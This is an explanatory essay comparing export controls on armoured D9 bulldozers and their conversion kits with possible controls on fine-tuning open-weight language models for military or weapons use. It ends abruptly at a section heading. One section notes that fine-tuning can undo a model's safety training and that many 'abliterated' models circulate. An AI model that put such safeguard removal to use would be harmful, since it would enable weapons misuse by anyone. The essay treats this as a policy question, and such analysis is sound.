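# Armoured Bulldozers and Open AI Models: What Export Controls on Converted Civilian Machines Show About Limits on Weapons Fine-Tuning

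## What the machines, the controls and the models are

*US D9 bulldozers arrive in Haifa Port to boost Israeli forces* (JNS, 2025) reports that a ship from the United States delivered dozens of Caterpillar D9 bulldozers to the port of Haifa on 9 July 2025. Army trucks took them to an Israel Defense Forces logistics centre, where, The Times of Israel reported, they were to get their armour. The D9 is a very large tracked tractor with a blade, used worldwide in mining, quarrying and road building. The bulldozers arrived as construction machines and became military vehicles afterwards, in a depot.

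Something similar now happens with software. Several AI companies publish the trained parameters of their language models for anyone to download, and whoever downloads a model can train it further for work the company never intended. Some of that work is military, and some could help a person make a weapon. Governments have decades of practice in controlling trade in machines that have both civilian and military uses, but very little in controlling models. This raises the question of how much of that practice carries over.

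### What an army wants with a bulldozer

Much of an army's earthmoving is the same work a road builder does, and a trench stops a tank whether or not the machine that dug it had armour. A US military video, *U.S. Soldiers Dig Deep to Stop the Enemy* (DVIDS, 2026), shows American soldiers digging an anti-tank trench with a Caterpillar D7, a smaller relative of the D9, during an exercise at Hohenfels, Germany, in April 2026. *Winning battles by moving earth* (Stewart, 2021) describes engineers at the same training area piling up berms and cutting ditches to stop vehicles. Their lieutenant wanted ground so unpleasant to cross that the enemy would look for another way. *Shape Terrain* (Lopez, 2025) gives both construction and combat as the Army's reasons for using the still smaller D6.

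Armoured D7 bulldozers do everything a normal bulldozer does, but "they can just do it while they're getting shot at," the reporter Thomas Gibbons-Neff explained in PRI's The World's *Iraq's army is fighting ISIS with bulldozers* (2017). In the battle for Mosul, Iraqi forces used bulldozers to clear streets and shelter infantry, and by 2017 the Pentagon had sent them more than 100 armoured D7s.

According to *Bulldozers to Baghdad*, by the retired Marine colonel Michael Howard, the Marines who invaded Iraq in March 2003 had four armoured D9s, alongside 54 bulldozers from the Navy's construction battalions and 12 Marine D7s. An Israeli firm had added 15 tons of armour, ballistic glass, machine guns, radios and other fittings to each 50-ton factory D9. Before the battle for Fallujah in November 2004, commanders reserved every D9 in Iraq for the assault and left all other bulldozer work to standard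 D7s and D8s. Two Army engineer officers announced that the D9s were no longer "bulldozers" but "urban assault breaching machines". Marines put a steel cage around each cab to set off rocket-propelled grenades before they reached it.

But the D9s were still commercial machines under their armour. Howard reports that at least 7 of the 12 D9s in action had broken down by the end of the battle because the supply system could not provide replacement fan belts.

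A rule could apply to the base machine, meaning the bulldozer as it leaves the factory, or to the conversion kit, meaning the armour, protective cab, sensors or remote control that someone adds for military use. A rule on the kit would still let an army dig trenches with the base machine, but a rule on the base machine would also affect every quarry that wants one.

### How export control works

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain things abroad. Most systems start from a control list. The British list, which *UK strategic export controls* explains, has two main categories. Military goods are "specially designed or modified for military use", while dual-use items have both civilian and military applications. "Specially designed" is the legal test for whether an item counts as made for a listed purpose, and an item does not meet it merely by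 being useful to soldiers.

Both categories cover software and technology as well as goods. "Technology" here includes data, information and technical assistance, so an email can be an export. Sending a listed item abroad without the right licence is a crime.

An item on the list can still be exported, because each licensing decision is a judgement about one item going to one buyer. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) notes that the United States might refuse an adversary an item that it lets an ally buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the US licences for dual-use items. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each review an application and recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without action, and a dispute procedure settles disagreements. BIS may check on the buyer before it decides and after the goods ship. It also maintains the Entity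 List, which names parties that the government reasonably believes to be involved in activities against US security or foreign policy, or at serious risk of becoming involved.

No list can name everything an army might find useful, so end-use controls, or catch-all controls, require a licence for some unlisted items because of who will use them or for what. *Military end-use controls*, UK government guidance revised in May 2026, says an exporter must contact the licensing office if it knows that an unlisted item may go into military equipment in an embargoed destination, or into making or maintaining such equipment. The same duty covers parts for military equipment that originally left Britain without authorisation. Officials can also inform an exporter that its item may end up with the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed destination, or with anyone who buys or does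 research for them, and the exporter then needs a licence. The guidance calls this power the "enhanced" control. Officials may use it only where the export could have a serious consequence, such as a threat to national security or an act of internal repression.

The guidance gives everyday examples. A company that gets an order for commercial spare parts must contact the office if it knows the parts will be used to repair a military aircraft in an embargoed country. A company that sells underwater survey equipment to a distributor in a country that raises no concern may still need a licence if officials tell the company they have judged that the distributor could fit the equipment to an embargoed navy's vessel.

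In May 2026 there were 17 embargoed destinations, including China, Iran and Russia but not Israel. Under the enhanced control, an unlisted bulldozer could therefore need a licence for export to the Iranian army but not to the Israeli army.

The European Union has a similar clause, Article 4 of its dual-use regulation. Austria's economy ministry's *Dual-Use Items* summarises it as two conditions, a critical end-use and knowledge of that end-use. The American rule, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, also depends on knowledge. It requires a licence for listed items when the exporter knows that they will serve a military end use in Burma, Cambodia, China or certain other countries. The knowledge requirement is a weakness, because a seller whose customer lies convincingly may not know the real end use.

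Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the missiles that deliver them, come under stricter controls. Under the UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help*, the controls apply even if the destination is not under embargo, and an exporter who only suspects that an item will be used for such weapons must notify the authorities. Advice on manufacture or maintenance can also need a licence. The guidance lists warning signs, such as a customer who is vague about the end use, declines the usual installation and training, or shows no interest in spare parts. Violators can face up to ten years in prison.

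Britain's weapons-of-mass-destruction controls do not apply to software or technology in the public domain, and its enhanced military control does not apply to software or technology generally available to the public. These exceptions have little bearing on a bulldozer, but they matter for a file that anyone can download.

National lists resemble one another because governments negotiate them together in four informal groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items) and the Missile Technology Control Regime each deal with one family of weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and general dual-use goods. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Cold War export control body. Its 42 member states include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, but not China or Israel.

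The members maintain two lists. The Munitions List has 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use, including tanks and other military vehicles. The dual-use list has nine categories, including special materials, electronics, computers, telecommunications and aerospace, but construction machinery does not appear in any of the category headings. Each state writes the lists into its own law and decides what to approve, since the Arrangement itself issues no licences. Twice a year, members report to one another on arms transfers and on certain dual-use sales and refusals outside the group.

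Changes to the lists need consensus, so any member can veto them. The members updated the lists in 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But Russia has blocked several additions, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. In response, a growing number of states and the EU have adopted their own controls. Members may therefore agree on controls for a new technology late or not at all, and national rules may differ in the meantime.

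### Weights, release and fine-tuning

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that computes with them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input.

Training sets the values of the weights. A program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the simplest version, each step replaces the weights $w$ with $w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $L$ is the error on the batch, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Fine-tuning follows the same procedure but starts from trained weights instead of random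 ones and uses a much smaller set of examples. It takes less computation because most of the training has already been done.

A company can keep the weights on its own servers, so that users send text in and get text back. The UK AI Security Institute notes that this leaves the company with a lot of control, because it can put content filters around the model and decide who gets access. Or the company can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and change it. Open-weight is a narrower idea than open source. Özcan and colleagues note that developers often hold back the training data and much of the code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without rebuilding it.

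The developer also cannot recall a model after publishing it, because copies spread, and users can switch off any filter outside the model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Many models on the site are derivative models, made by fine-tuning or otherwise changing another model. This matters to governments because open models are capable enough to be a concern. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and Özcan and colleagues describe the gap as narrowing since then.

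Fine-tuning can change a model's willingness to do a task or its skill at it. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, but that training is stored in the weights, so more training can undo it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face, all with the safeguards deliberately removed. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else. Removing a refusal teaches the model nothing new, so it can then answer only from what it had already learned. Adding skill takes examples of the task, and one has to measure how much a modest set of examples can add to a given model.

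### Two meanings of weapons fine-tuning

The phrase "weapons fine-tuning" covers two activities that have little in common except the method.

One is fine-tuning for military tasks such as sifting intelligence, planning operations and choosing targets. Armies are lawful institutions, and most governments want their own to have good software, so when they object, it is to a particular user. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it. An American official could object to that and still accept the US Army doing the same. Conventional arms raise the same problem, and the buyer's identity decides most cases.

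The other is fine-tuning for help in making chemical, biological or other weapons. Here the user's nationality does not determine whether the use is acceptable, since treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright for the states that have joined them. The user of concern may not be a state at all. The British government coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, an expert review. Summarising it, Özcan and colleagues describe broad agreement that future models will very probably give significant help to motivated people with average expertise, in areas that include the creation of new pathogens. That is a forecast, and in mid-2025 they also wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. Biological weapons were again among the concerns in the 2026 edition, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights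 Emerging Risks*. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports from the same edition that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

British law already treats the two purposes differently. Its military control depends largely on the destination, while its weapons-of-mass-destruction control does not. Refusing a licence to a foreign army would not stop someone inside the country from misusing a downloaded model, because export controls mostly don't cover domestic activity. Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model would not make it worse at picking targets. The two purposes sometimes overlap, most clearly when a state runs a secret biological weapons programme, but a proposal is hard to assess unless it specifies which kind of fine-tuning it is meant to stop.

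With a converted bulldozer, a government can try to control the base machine, the conversion kit or the user. The base machine probably corresponds to the published base model. The kit's counterpart is less clear. It might be the fine-tuning data, the training software, the computers that run it or the people who know how, and these reach users by different routes. The user could be an army with a procurement office or an unknown individual. Any control also needs a point of control, a step such as a sale, a shipment or a release at which someone can still refuse or attach conditions. If controls applied to the bulldozer, its armour or its buyer, which of these has a counterpart for a model, and who would be able to refuse?

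## How the Caterpillar D9 gets its armour and remote control

Armies were putting armour on Caterpillar tractors a decade before the D9 existed. For the Normandy landings of June 1944, the British 79th Armoured Division needed machines that could clear obstacles off the beaches, and then rubble off the roads, while German troops fired at the drivers. Jack Olding and Company of Hatfield, Caterpillar's British distributor, fitted armour to the D7. The typical D-Day bulldozer was a standard D7 with armour over its engine and cab, according to Equipment World's *How bulldozers and heroic operators helped demolish Hitler's Atlantic wall*.

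The armoured D7 proved too slow to keep up with tanks as the Allies moved inland, so the British also removed the turret from a Centaur tank and fitted a blade. Armies still choose between these two designs. An armoured tractor is slower and less well protected than a tank with a blade, but it costs far less and pushes very well.

The tractor can also become a civilian machine again. Earthmovers describes a Caterpillar that landed in Normandy with the 79th and later worked in Scottish forestry. Its new owners found army green under the paint, and the Royal Engineers' records confirmed its history.

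### Fifteen tons of armour

The Israeli army began using the D9 in the 1950s and for decades used it in combat without armour. In Lebanon in 1982, D9s cut routes through the mountains and cleared mines on the front line, and the army then developed armour kits to protect the drivers. Howard, the retired Marine colonel, dates the fully converted machine to the 1990s.

The factory supplies all the earthmoving equipment. The current D9, on sale since late 2020, weighs 49,988 kg in working order and has a net 452 horsepower, according to Caterpillar's *New Cat D9 Dozer lowers owning and operating costs for applications worldwide*. Its blade holds 13.6 or 16.6 cubic metres, depending on the type, or roughly 20 tonnes of loose soil per push. The ripper, a steel claw at the back, breaks up rock and frozen ground. Most of Israel's armoured D9s are the older, 405-horsepower D9R.

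The sales brochure *Armored D9 Multi-Task Tractor* describes the conversion kit from the Ramta division of Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms company. Ramta fits a specially made cab, which export rules can treat separately from the tractor. The cab seats a driver and a commander behind armoured glass and has radios, a fire-suppression system and racks for the crew's weapons. More armour covers the engine, the fuel and oil tanks, the electrical system and the hydraulics that lift the blade. Weapon mounts and searchlights are standard, and smoke grenade launchers are optional. The customer decides what threats the armour must withstand, so the level of protection may differ considerably between armoured D9s.

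In 2006 the army added slat armour to many D9Rs. This cage of bars works much like the one the Marines improvised for Fallujah. In 2019 Israel's defence ministry chose a more elaborate defence for the D9, Iron Fist, made by the Israeli company Elbit. *Elbit's Iron Fist wins $250m Israel Defense Ministry deal* describes a set of optical sensors, radar and launchers that detects an incoming missile and stops it before it hits. The $250 million was a market estimate of the work over ten years, and it also covered a new troop carrier.

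The armour makes the D9 about 30 per cent heavier on the same engine. Army Technology's *Armoured D9R Dozer* gives 48 tonnes for the bare machine and 62 for the armoured one, so the power drops from 8.4 horsepower per tonne to 6.5. A bulldozer does most of its work at about walking pace, so this matters less than it would for a fast vehicle. The weight is more of a problem when the machine has to be moved a long distance. American forces in Iraq depended on the Army's tank transporters to carry their D9s, and Howard quotes an officer who complained that a twelve-hour move to Najaf in 2004 had taken six days.

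The conversion takes place outside Caterpillar's factory. Army Technology lists IAI, Israel Military Industries and the army itself as doing the fitting. The army's central maintenance depot designed the D9R's armour with IAI and Caterpillar's Israeli importer, so the local dealer took part in the conversion, as in wartime Britain.

In combat the armoured D9 digs firing positions for tanks, raises earth barriers, opens roads, sets off buried bombs and knocks down buildings. In the Jenin refugee camp in April 2002, about a dozen D9s widened alleys for tanks and detonated booby traps. After an ambush killed 13 soldiers, the army used them to flatten the centre of the camp, and the remaining fighters surrendered. The army has also demolished thousands of Palestinian homes with D9s, which is their most disputed use. The kit has some civilian uses too. In its brochure, Ramta offers the same armoured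 machine for clearing mines after a war and for disaster relief, and in 2010 armoured D9s cut firebreaks through a forest fire on Mount Carmel.

### Israeli armour for American bulldozers

The fighting in the West Bank impressed the US Army, which ordered a dozen D9s in 2002, according to StrategyPage's *Support* (2002). Army engineers had long wanted the Grizzly, an obstacle-clearing vehicle built on the M1 tank chassis, and had planned to buy nearly 400. The Grizzly had better protection, and StrategyPage conceded that a D9 would be in serious trouble against tanks or heavy anti-tank missiles. But a Grizzly cost several million dollars, and nobody could deliver one quickly. A new D9 and its armour each took about three months to arrive.

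StrategyPage put the tractor at $500,000 and the Israeli kit at $120,000, which makes the armour about a fifth of the combined price. The whole order, with installation and shipping, came to about $8 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because Stars and Stripes' *Army's new D9 bulldozer digs into duty in Kuwait* (2003) put the cost at about $1 million a machine and counted nine of them, not twelve. Howard also reports that nine arrived in Kuwait in February 2003, for the Army and the Marines together, and seven more that autumn.

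*Victory Sappers* (Martin and Johnson, 2003), an account by two Army officers in the engineers' own journal, called the armoured D9s "tremendously effective" in Iraqi towns, where they led the way into several battles. Howard describes how the Marines used them in Fallujah the following year. A D9 broke through a wall at a point the infantry had picked, so the infantry could avoid most of the bombs and booby traps the defenders had prepared. The D9s worked in pairs with tanks on either side. Rocket-propelled grenades hit them repeatedly, but none penetrated a cab and no D9 operator died in the battle. Howard is an enthusiast who ends by toasting the machine, but his claim that no operator died is specific, and other veterans could easily have corrected it if it were false.

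The US Army went to Israel for armour for the American-made D9 because Israel had a finished kit, already used in street fighting, and crews who could teach others to use it. The skill of armouring bulldozers was not rare. Caterpillar's *Machine Applications* lists crew protection kits for the Army's D6 and D7 bulldozers, as well as armour kits that protect the operator and sensitive parts of an older D7 during mine clearing. U.S. Army's *Add-on-armor team empowers engineers, saves lives* describes soldiers in Iraq who bolted armour onto 27 pieces of equipment, including bulldozers, in less than two months. If Israel had refused, the Americans would probably have armoured their D9s anyway, but later and with somewhat weaker protection. A buyer with poorer workshops would have faced a longer delay and even weaker protection.

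### Panda, the D9 without a driver

Anti-tank missiles can defeat the D9's armour. In Gaza in July 2014, one killed a D9's operator and wounded its commander. The obvious remedy is to operate the machine remotely, which the Israeli army had already been doing to clear mines since at least 2006. Its current system comes from ELTA, another IAI division. IAI calls the machine RobDozer and the army calls it Panda, as Lappin explains in *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system*. The Jerusalem Post's *Inside the IDF push to deploy smarter, faster robots across the frontlines* dates its operational service from 2022.

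Panda is a conversion kit too, and ELTA installs it on a standard D9. The kit operates the steering, blade and ripper in place of a driver. An army technology officer quoted in CTech's *Robots of war* considers it a breakthrough that the bulldozer keeps all its functions under remote control. Soldiers can use it to uncover bombs buried in a road, which takes fine control of the blade. The machine also keeps its protection. IAI's RobDozer page advertises 15 tons of armour and an armoured cab, so a crew could presumably still drive it.

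Sensors replace the driver's eyes. According to IAI's contract announcement, they send live video to the operator and let the machine detect and steer around obstacles in any weather and visibility. Defence Blog lists cameras, a laser sensor, a scanner and radars for the Sahar, another IAI ground robot, and the Panda's set is probably similar.

A data link carries video to the operator and commands back to the bulldozer. The Jerusalem Post understands that the army recently raised the link's range from 3–5 kilometres to tens of kilometres. That would let operators, who were already out of rifle range but still close to the fighting, work from well behind the front.

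The operator controls the D9 remotely with a rugged tablet and a controller like the one for a PlayStation. According to a September 2026 Ynetnews account, the screen displays the machine's route, the obstacles and the video. Maayan, who heads the Panda project and gives only her first name for security reasons, wanted the controls to feel somewhat like a computer game because young soldiers take to that easily.

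The operator can also hand over a whole task, and Maayan calls this autonomy the system's major advantage over plain remote control. The machine can drive from one point to another, clear a route or build an earth barrier to dimensions the operator sets. To build the barrier, the software has to track the machine's position, the blade's height and the shape of the ground after each pass, and keep the machine pushing earth until the ground matches the plan. Maayan says a person finds it very hard to build an accurate barrier "at two in the morning, in fog or under fire", while the machine does so at the push of a button and much more precisely. That is plausible, since software does not get tired, but it is a maker's claim and no measurements accompany it.

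It is harder to tell how much of this autonomy the army uses in battle. IAI promised long missions "with no human intervention" when it announced the contract. But in April 2025 the news agency AFP reported in *Israel's unmanned bulldozers breaking ground in Gaza war* (SpaceDaily, 2025) that humans were operating these vehicles and that future versions could be autonomous. Most likely, soldiers in combat mostly drive the Panda by remote control and give it simple stretches of work to do alone. Tal Mimran, a lecturer in international law whom AFP interviewed, thinks people will have to stay involved in any case, because somebody must make decisions when something unusual happens.

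IAI gave its best-known demonstration on 26 March 2025, when reporters at a company site near Tel Aviv watched an unmanned D9 dig up a field while its operator was at a military trade show in Alabama. A photograph in The Jakarta Post's *Israel's unmanned bulldozers breaking ground in Gaza war* (2025) shows the scene. Ergozi, in *RoboDozer*, calls this a milestone, but a bulldozer's low speed makes it relatively easy to drive from another continent. If the signal went through a geostationary satellite, the video and the answering command would together take about half a second. A D9 at its top speed of about 12 kilometres an hour covers less than two metres in that time, and it digs much more slowly. The demonstration showed that the link and the controls work over a great distance on a quiet test site, but an enemy jamming radio signals would be a harder test.

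The evidence from the war is better, though nearly all of it comes from the army and IAI. An earlier Ynetnews report carried the army's announcement that it was using unmanned D9s operationally in Gaza for the first time, and called this the world's first significant use of such robots in combat. The use of remote-controlled D9s in 2006 makes "first" doubtful. An Israeli military official told AFP more cautiously that the army had used robotic tools for over a decade "but in very small numbers" and was now using them in large-scale warfare. AFP reported growing use in Gaza and later in Lebanon. In October 2024 IAI released a video of unmanned D9s and troop carriers at work in what appeared to Lappin to be the Gaza Strip. ערוץ 7's *מחסלים, הורסים ומטהרים* (2026), a Hebrew news item, reports that the army's robots were also operating in the West Bank by November 2026, but does not name the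 models.

Maayan reports that Pandas have come back from battle with their driver's compartments completely destroyed by direct hits. If so, the kit has saved lives, because a crew would have been sitting there. It has also made commanders willing to take on more dangerous tasks. A security official told CTech that there were tasks commanders "would have thought ten times before carrying out" for fear of deaths, and that they could now send a machine. In the worst case, the army loses a bulldozer. An army with remote control will therefore probably use bulldozers in more places and take more risks with them, as well as protecting soldiers who would have gone anyway.

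Each Panda still needs its own operator. In the September 2026 account, IAI described a "one-to-many" system in which one person would supervise a group of bulldozers, scout vehicles and supply trucks that communicate with one another, and would step in only when necessary. IAI is still developing this system, which would rely much more on autonomous functions than the present one does because one person cannot steer several vehicles at once.

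The remote-control kit is less specific to the D9 than the armour is. About ten and a half months into the Gaza war, the defence ministry had ordered around $26 million worth of kits to convert D9s. A senior industry official told CTech that the same method would work on any manned vehicle. The army has since converted several hundred M113s, Vietnam-era troop carriers that it had been about to sell for scrap. Each conversion takes several weeks, according to The Jerusalem Post, and thousands more M113s are waiting to be converted.

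### Remote control in mines

Mining companies can buy much of this from the factory. Caterpillar's specifications for the D9 list an optional system, Command for dozing, with several levels of remote control. For the larger D10, Caterpillar also offers semi-autonomous operation and automatic blade control. The mine's office can send the machine a plan of where to cut and how much earth to move, and the system keeps the blade from cutting too deep. This is close to what the Panda does when it builds an earth barrier. Mining companies, too, want to keep operators out of danger.

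The two systems differ mostly in where they are used. A mining company knows its site, can put up its own radio masts and keep people away from the machine. An army has none of these advantages on enemy ground, so a military kit needs a tougher radio link and better ways to detect unmapped obstacles.

### Conversions without an arms industry

People without an arms industry behind them have also armoured construction machines. In June 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a business owner with a grievance against the town of Granby, Colorado, drove a bulldozer he had armoured himself through 13 buildings. Police gunfire did not stop it, but it got stuck and Heemeyer shot himself. Nobody else died. In Iraq and Syria, Islamic State fighters covered trucks and earthmoving machines with steel, often to carry bombs. Such vehicles are crude, and most armies could destroy one fairly easily, but they need to work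 only once. Their builders can do without spare parts, trained crews or a kit from Ramta, so export controls have little effect on anyone who already has a bulldozer and steel.

### Tractor, kit, crew and spare parts

The prices of an armoured D9's parts are a poor guide to their military value. By StrategyPage's figures, the tractor makes up four-fifths of the cost, but without armour it is nearly useless in a street full of gunmen. How much of the value comes from the armour depends on the job, since a tractor digging a trench well behind the front needs none.

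The base machine matters a great deal even in combat. Fallujah allows a fairly clean comparison because the Marines there also had armoured D7s and the M9, a smaller armoured earthmover. Robert Bodisch, who commanded a tank company in the battle, told Howard that the infantry preferred the D9. In one district it was the only machine that could level reinforced concrete buildings. All three machines had armour, so the D9's size and power must have made most of the difference. Engineers in Kuwait had found the same thing outside combat. The D9's ripper broke through a layer of limestone that the D7 could not, and an operator told Stars and Stripes that the D9 did twice as much work in the same time.

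Armour lets a D9 go in ahead of the infantry instead of staying out of range. Remote control lets it go where a commander would not send a crew even behind armour. Rough protection is easy to make, as the D7 of 1944 and the soldiers' add-on plates show. Protecting a whole machine well takes more skill, and building a remote-control system like the Panda takes more still, so a supplier who refused to sell such a system would have more influence over the buyer than one who refused to sell steel plate.

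A converted D9 also needs a trained crew. The American D9s had proved themselves in the invasion of Iraq, but by early 2004 newly arrived staff officers saw each one as "just another bulldozer". They scattered the machines across western Iraq with little maintenance and no special training for the operators. The Americans got much less out of the D9s as a result, although the tractors and armour had not changed. That autumn the Marines gathered 12 D9s near Fallujah and set up a school, where crews practised on buildings with the tanks and infantry they would fight beside, using methods that came largely from the Israeli army. A tablet and a game controller may make the remote-controlled Panda quicker to learn to drive, but its operator still has to know which walls to knock down and when to do it.

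An army that uses D9s needs a continuing supply of spare parts. The D9 was not in the regular US inventory, so the Marines relied on Caterpillar's technicians and Israeli contacts, and took parts from one machine to repair another. They still ran out of fan belts, and in Fallujah the mechanics kept some of the D9s running with belts made of communications wire. Parts are easier to find for a common civilian model, because quarries everywhere need the same ones. Caterpillar still sells a D9 GC, and the company's *D9 GC* says the machine's major components will look familiar to owners of the old D9R. A manufacturer that stopped supplying parts could therefore slowly wear down a fleet it had already sold, but only if dealers and other owners did not pass the parts on.

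## How US export rules classify a bulldozer and its armoured cab

An American company that wants to export a bulldozer must first find out which control list, if any, covers it. It starts with the State Department's United States Munitions List, which covers weapons and other distinctly military equipment. The Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items and military items that the government considers less sensitive. An item that falls under Commerce's rules but has no entry on its list is classified as EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations, and most EAR99 exports need no licence.

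A D9 bulldozer can fall under different entries on the US export control lists, depending on what is fitted to it. For a sale to Israel, the entry can determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

### The entry for military construction equipment

The American entry for military bulldozers comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement's Munitions List, where item ML17.b covers construction equipment "specially designed for military use". The matching US entry used to be 0A018.a, which covered construction equipment "built to military specifications". That phrase fits a bulldozer that an army orders to its own requirements more obviously than it fits a cab that someone adds to a civilian machine.

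In September 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarification of the Classification of Crew Protection Kits* (2008) added these kits by name to 0A018.a, which the Departments of Commerce, State and Defense had concluded already covered them. It describes the kits as items that can serve as protective cabs on construction equipment in a military or otherwise hostile environment. Officially, the rule created no new controls, so anyone who had been exporting such cabs as ordinary civilian parts had been using the wrong classification.

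The next change came from a review of export controls that President Obama ordered in 2009. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), which took effect in January 2014, inherently military items stayed on the State Department's list. A type of item common in civilian life stayed only if it gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and almost nobody else sold it. Items that met neither condition, but still differed from civilian goods in form and fit, went into a new part of the Commerce list called the 600 series.

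Military construction equipment, already on the Commerce list, moved to a new 600-series entry, 0A617. The 0 is the category for nuclear and miscellaneous items, the A stands for equipment, the 6 marks the 600 series, and the 17 refers to Wassenaar's ML17.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, a proposal from May 2012, would have put the equipment and its protective cabs in paragraph 0A617.a, under national-security controls. The rules now in force instead put the equipment in 0A617.y.1 and its specially designed parts, including protective cabs, in 0A617.y.2. Paragraph .y is exempt from the national-security controls on the rest of the entry. The wording and licence terms are the same in the Bureau's *Category 0—Nuclear Materials, Facilities, and Equipment*, from May 2024, and in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online edition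 of the regulations, as of 12 August 2026.

Exporters need a licence to send most items in 0A617 anywhere except Canada. Items in paragraph .y need one only for China, Russia and Venezuela, on grounds of regional stability, and for a few countries under anti-terrorism controls. Israel is in neither group, so a company could ship a protective cab for a D9 there without a Commerce Department licence, unless the buyer was under some other restriction.

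Paragraph .y is a low ranking for a part that keeps a driver alive in street fighting. It also covers shipping containers, field generators and searchlights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) described the items in the corresponding paragraph for warships as having "little or no military significance". It still kept minor items on the list because the government learns from licence applications that someone in a certain country has a military vehicle or needs one repaired, and can then restrict the supply if circumstances change.

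### What "specially designed" means

Both .y.1 and .y.2 depend on the words "specially designed". The definition works in two stages, which officials call "catch and release".

An item can fall into the catch in two ways. Its development may have given it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for its meeting the description in the entry, or it may be a part, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed item. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the first way applies only if someone did something during development to make the item fit the description. A civilian D9 is not caught, because Caterpillar designed it for civilian work, but an armoured cab is caught if its designers made it for a military bulldozer.

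The rule is intentionally broad. If a vehicle's only listed characteristic is that it is for military use, any part deliberately made for that vehicle and unique to it counts as peculiarly responsible, whatever the part does. One industry organisation argued that speedometers, instrument panels and tyre-pressure monitors have little or no military significance and asked for lighter controls on them, but the bureau declined.

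The release stage then frees parts and software that do not deserve control:

- Screws, bolts, washers, springs, wire and similar hardware are always free.
- A part is free if it is common to the military vehicle and an unlisted civilian vehicle already in production.
- A part is free if documents from the time show that its developers meant it for both listed and unlisted vehicles, or for no particular product.
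- A part is free if the Commerce Department has ruled, with the agreement of State and Defense, that it does not warrant control.

The bolts that hold armour onto a D9 therefore need no licence as military parts, and neither does a fan belt that also fits an ordinary truck. Armoured glass cut for one military cab would probably still be controlled as a military part.

A complete bulldozer cannot use these releases, which makes the definition harder to apply to a machine that left the factory as a civilian one. The D9's engine and tracks were not developed for war, but the armoured version as a whole was. The converted machine most likely counts as specially designed for military use, because otherwise 0A617.y.1 would not cover any military bulldozer that began as a civilian one.

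The entry also defines "modified", but only for paragraph .y.3, which covers shipping containers and similar vehicle bodies. The definition would suit this problem well, because it means any structural, electrical, mechanical or other change that gives a non-military item military capabilities equivalent to those of a specially designed one. A converted bulldozer still has to pass the "specially designed" test, even though a converted container can be listed because someone modified it. The British list avoids this gap because it also covers modified goods.

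### Armour on the State Department's list

Several paragraphs of the State Department's list could apply to an armoured D9. In the July 2026 text of eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, Category VII covers ground vehicles. Its paragraph (e) includes armoured support vehicles, such as combat engineer vehicles, that can drive off-road and are specially designed to move with combat vehicles or troops in close support. A D9 that clears a street for tanks fits this description well.

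A vehicle counts as armoured if it has an integrated, fully armoured hull or cab, or add-on armour that protects to level III of a National Institute of Justice standard, which roughly means that it stops ordinary military rifle bullets. A support vehicle that could take such armour but has not been fitted with it does not count, so the bare D9 is not classed as armoured. The definition applies whether the vehicle has wheels or tracks, and whether a driver or a remote operator controls it.

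The protective cab alone is in the most lightly controlled part of 0A617. But a D9 fitted with that cab may count as having a fully armoured cab, and so may belong on the State Department's list, where exports to Israel also need a licence. The exporter could also reasonably reply that a cab protects the driver and does not turn a tractor into a vehicle designed to support troops.

A third possible classification is entry 0A606.a on the Commerce list, which covers military vehicles that the State Department's list leaves out. One of its signs of military design is armour over vital parts such as fuel tanks or cabs. An exporter needs a licence to send these vehicles anywhere except Canada. The next paragraph, 0A606.b, covers unarmed civilian vehicles that were later armoured, but it requires a transmission that drives the front and rear wheels, and the D9 runs on tracks.

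The types of armour divide between the two departments as well:

- Active protection systems, such as the Iron Fist that Israel chose for its D9s, are on the State Department's list. So is reactive armour, which carries explosive to disrupt an incoming warhead.
- Slat armour and composite armour are on that list if they are specially designed for a Category VII vehicle. A slat cage for a D9 therefore belongs there only if the D9 itself does.
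- Category VII does not name ordinary steel plate for an engine or fuel tank. Plate for a military bulldozer probably falls under 0A617.y.2 with the cab.

If an American company made Ramta's conversion kit, it would have to classify the parts separately. The cab would fall under 0A617.y.2 and the searchlights perhaps under 0A617.y.5, but Category VII lists gun mounts.

The rules treat remote control similarly. Category VII includes kits that make a vehicle unmanned or driver-optional, if they are specially designed for a vehicle in that category and include remote or autonomous steering, acceleration and braking, and a control system. A kit like the Panda would qualify if its makers designed it for an armoured D9 already in that category, but not if they designed the same hardware for a plain tractor.

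### Whether the plain D9 has an entry

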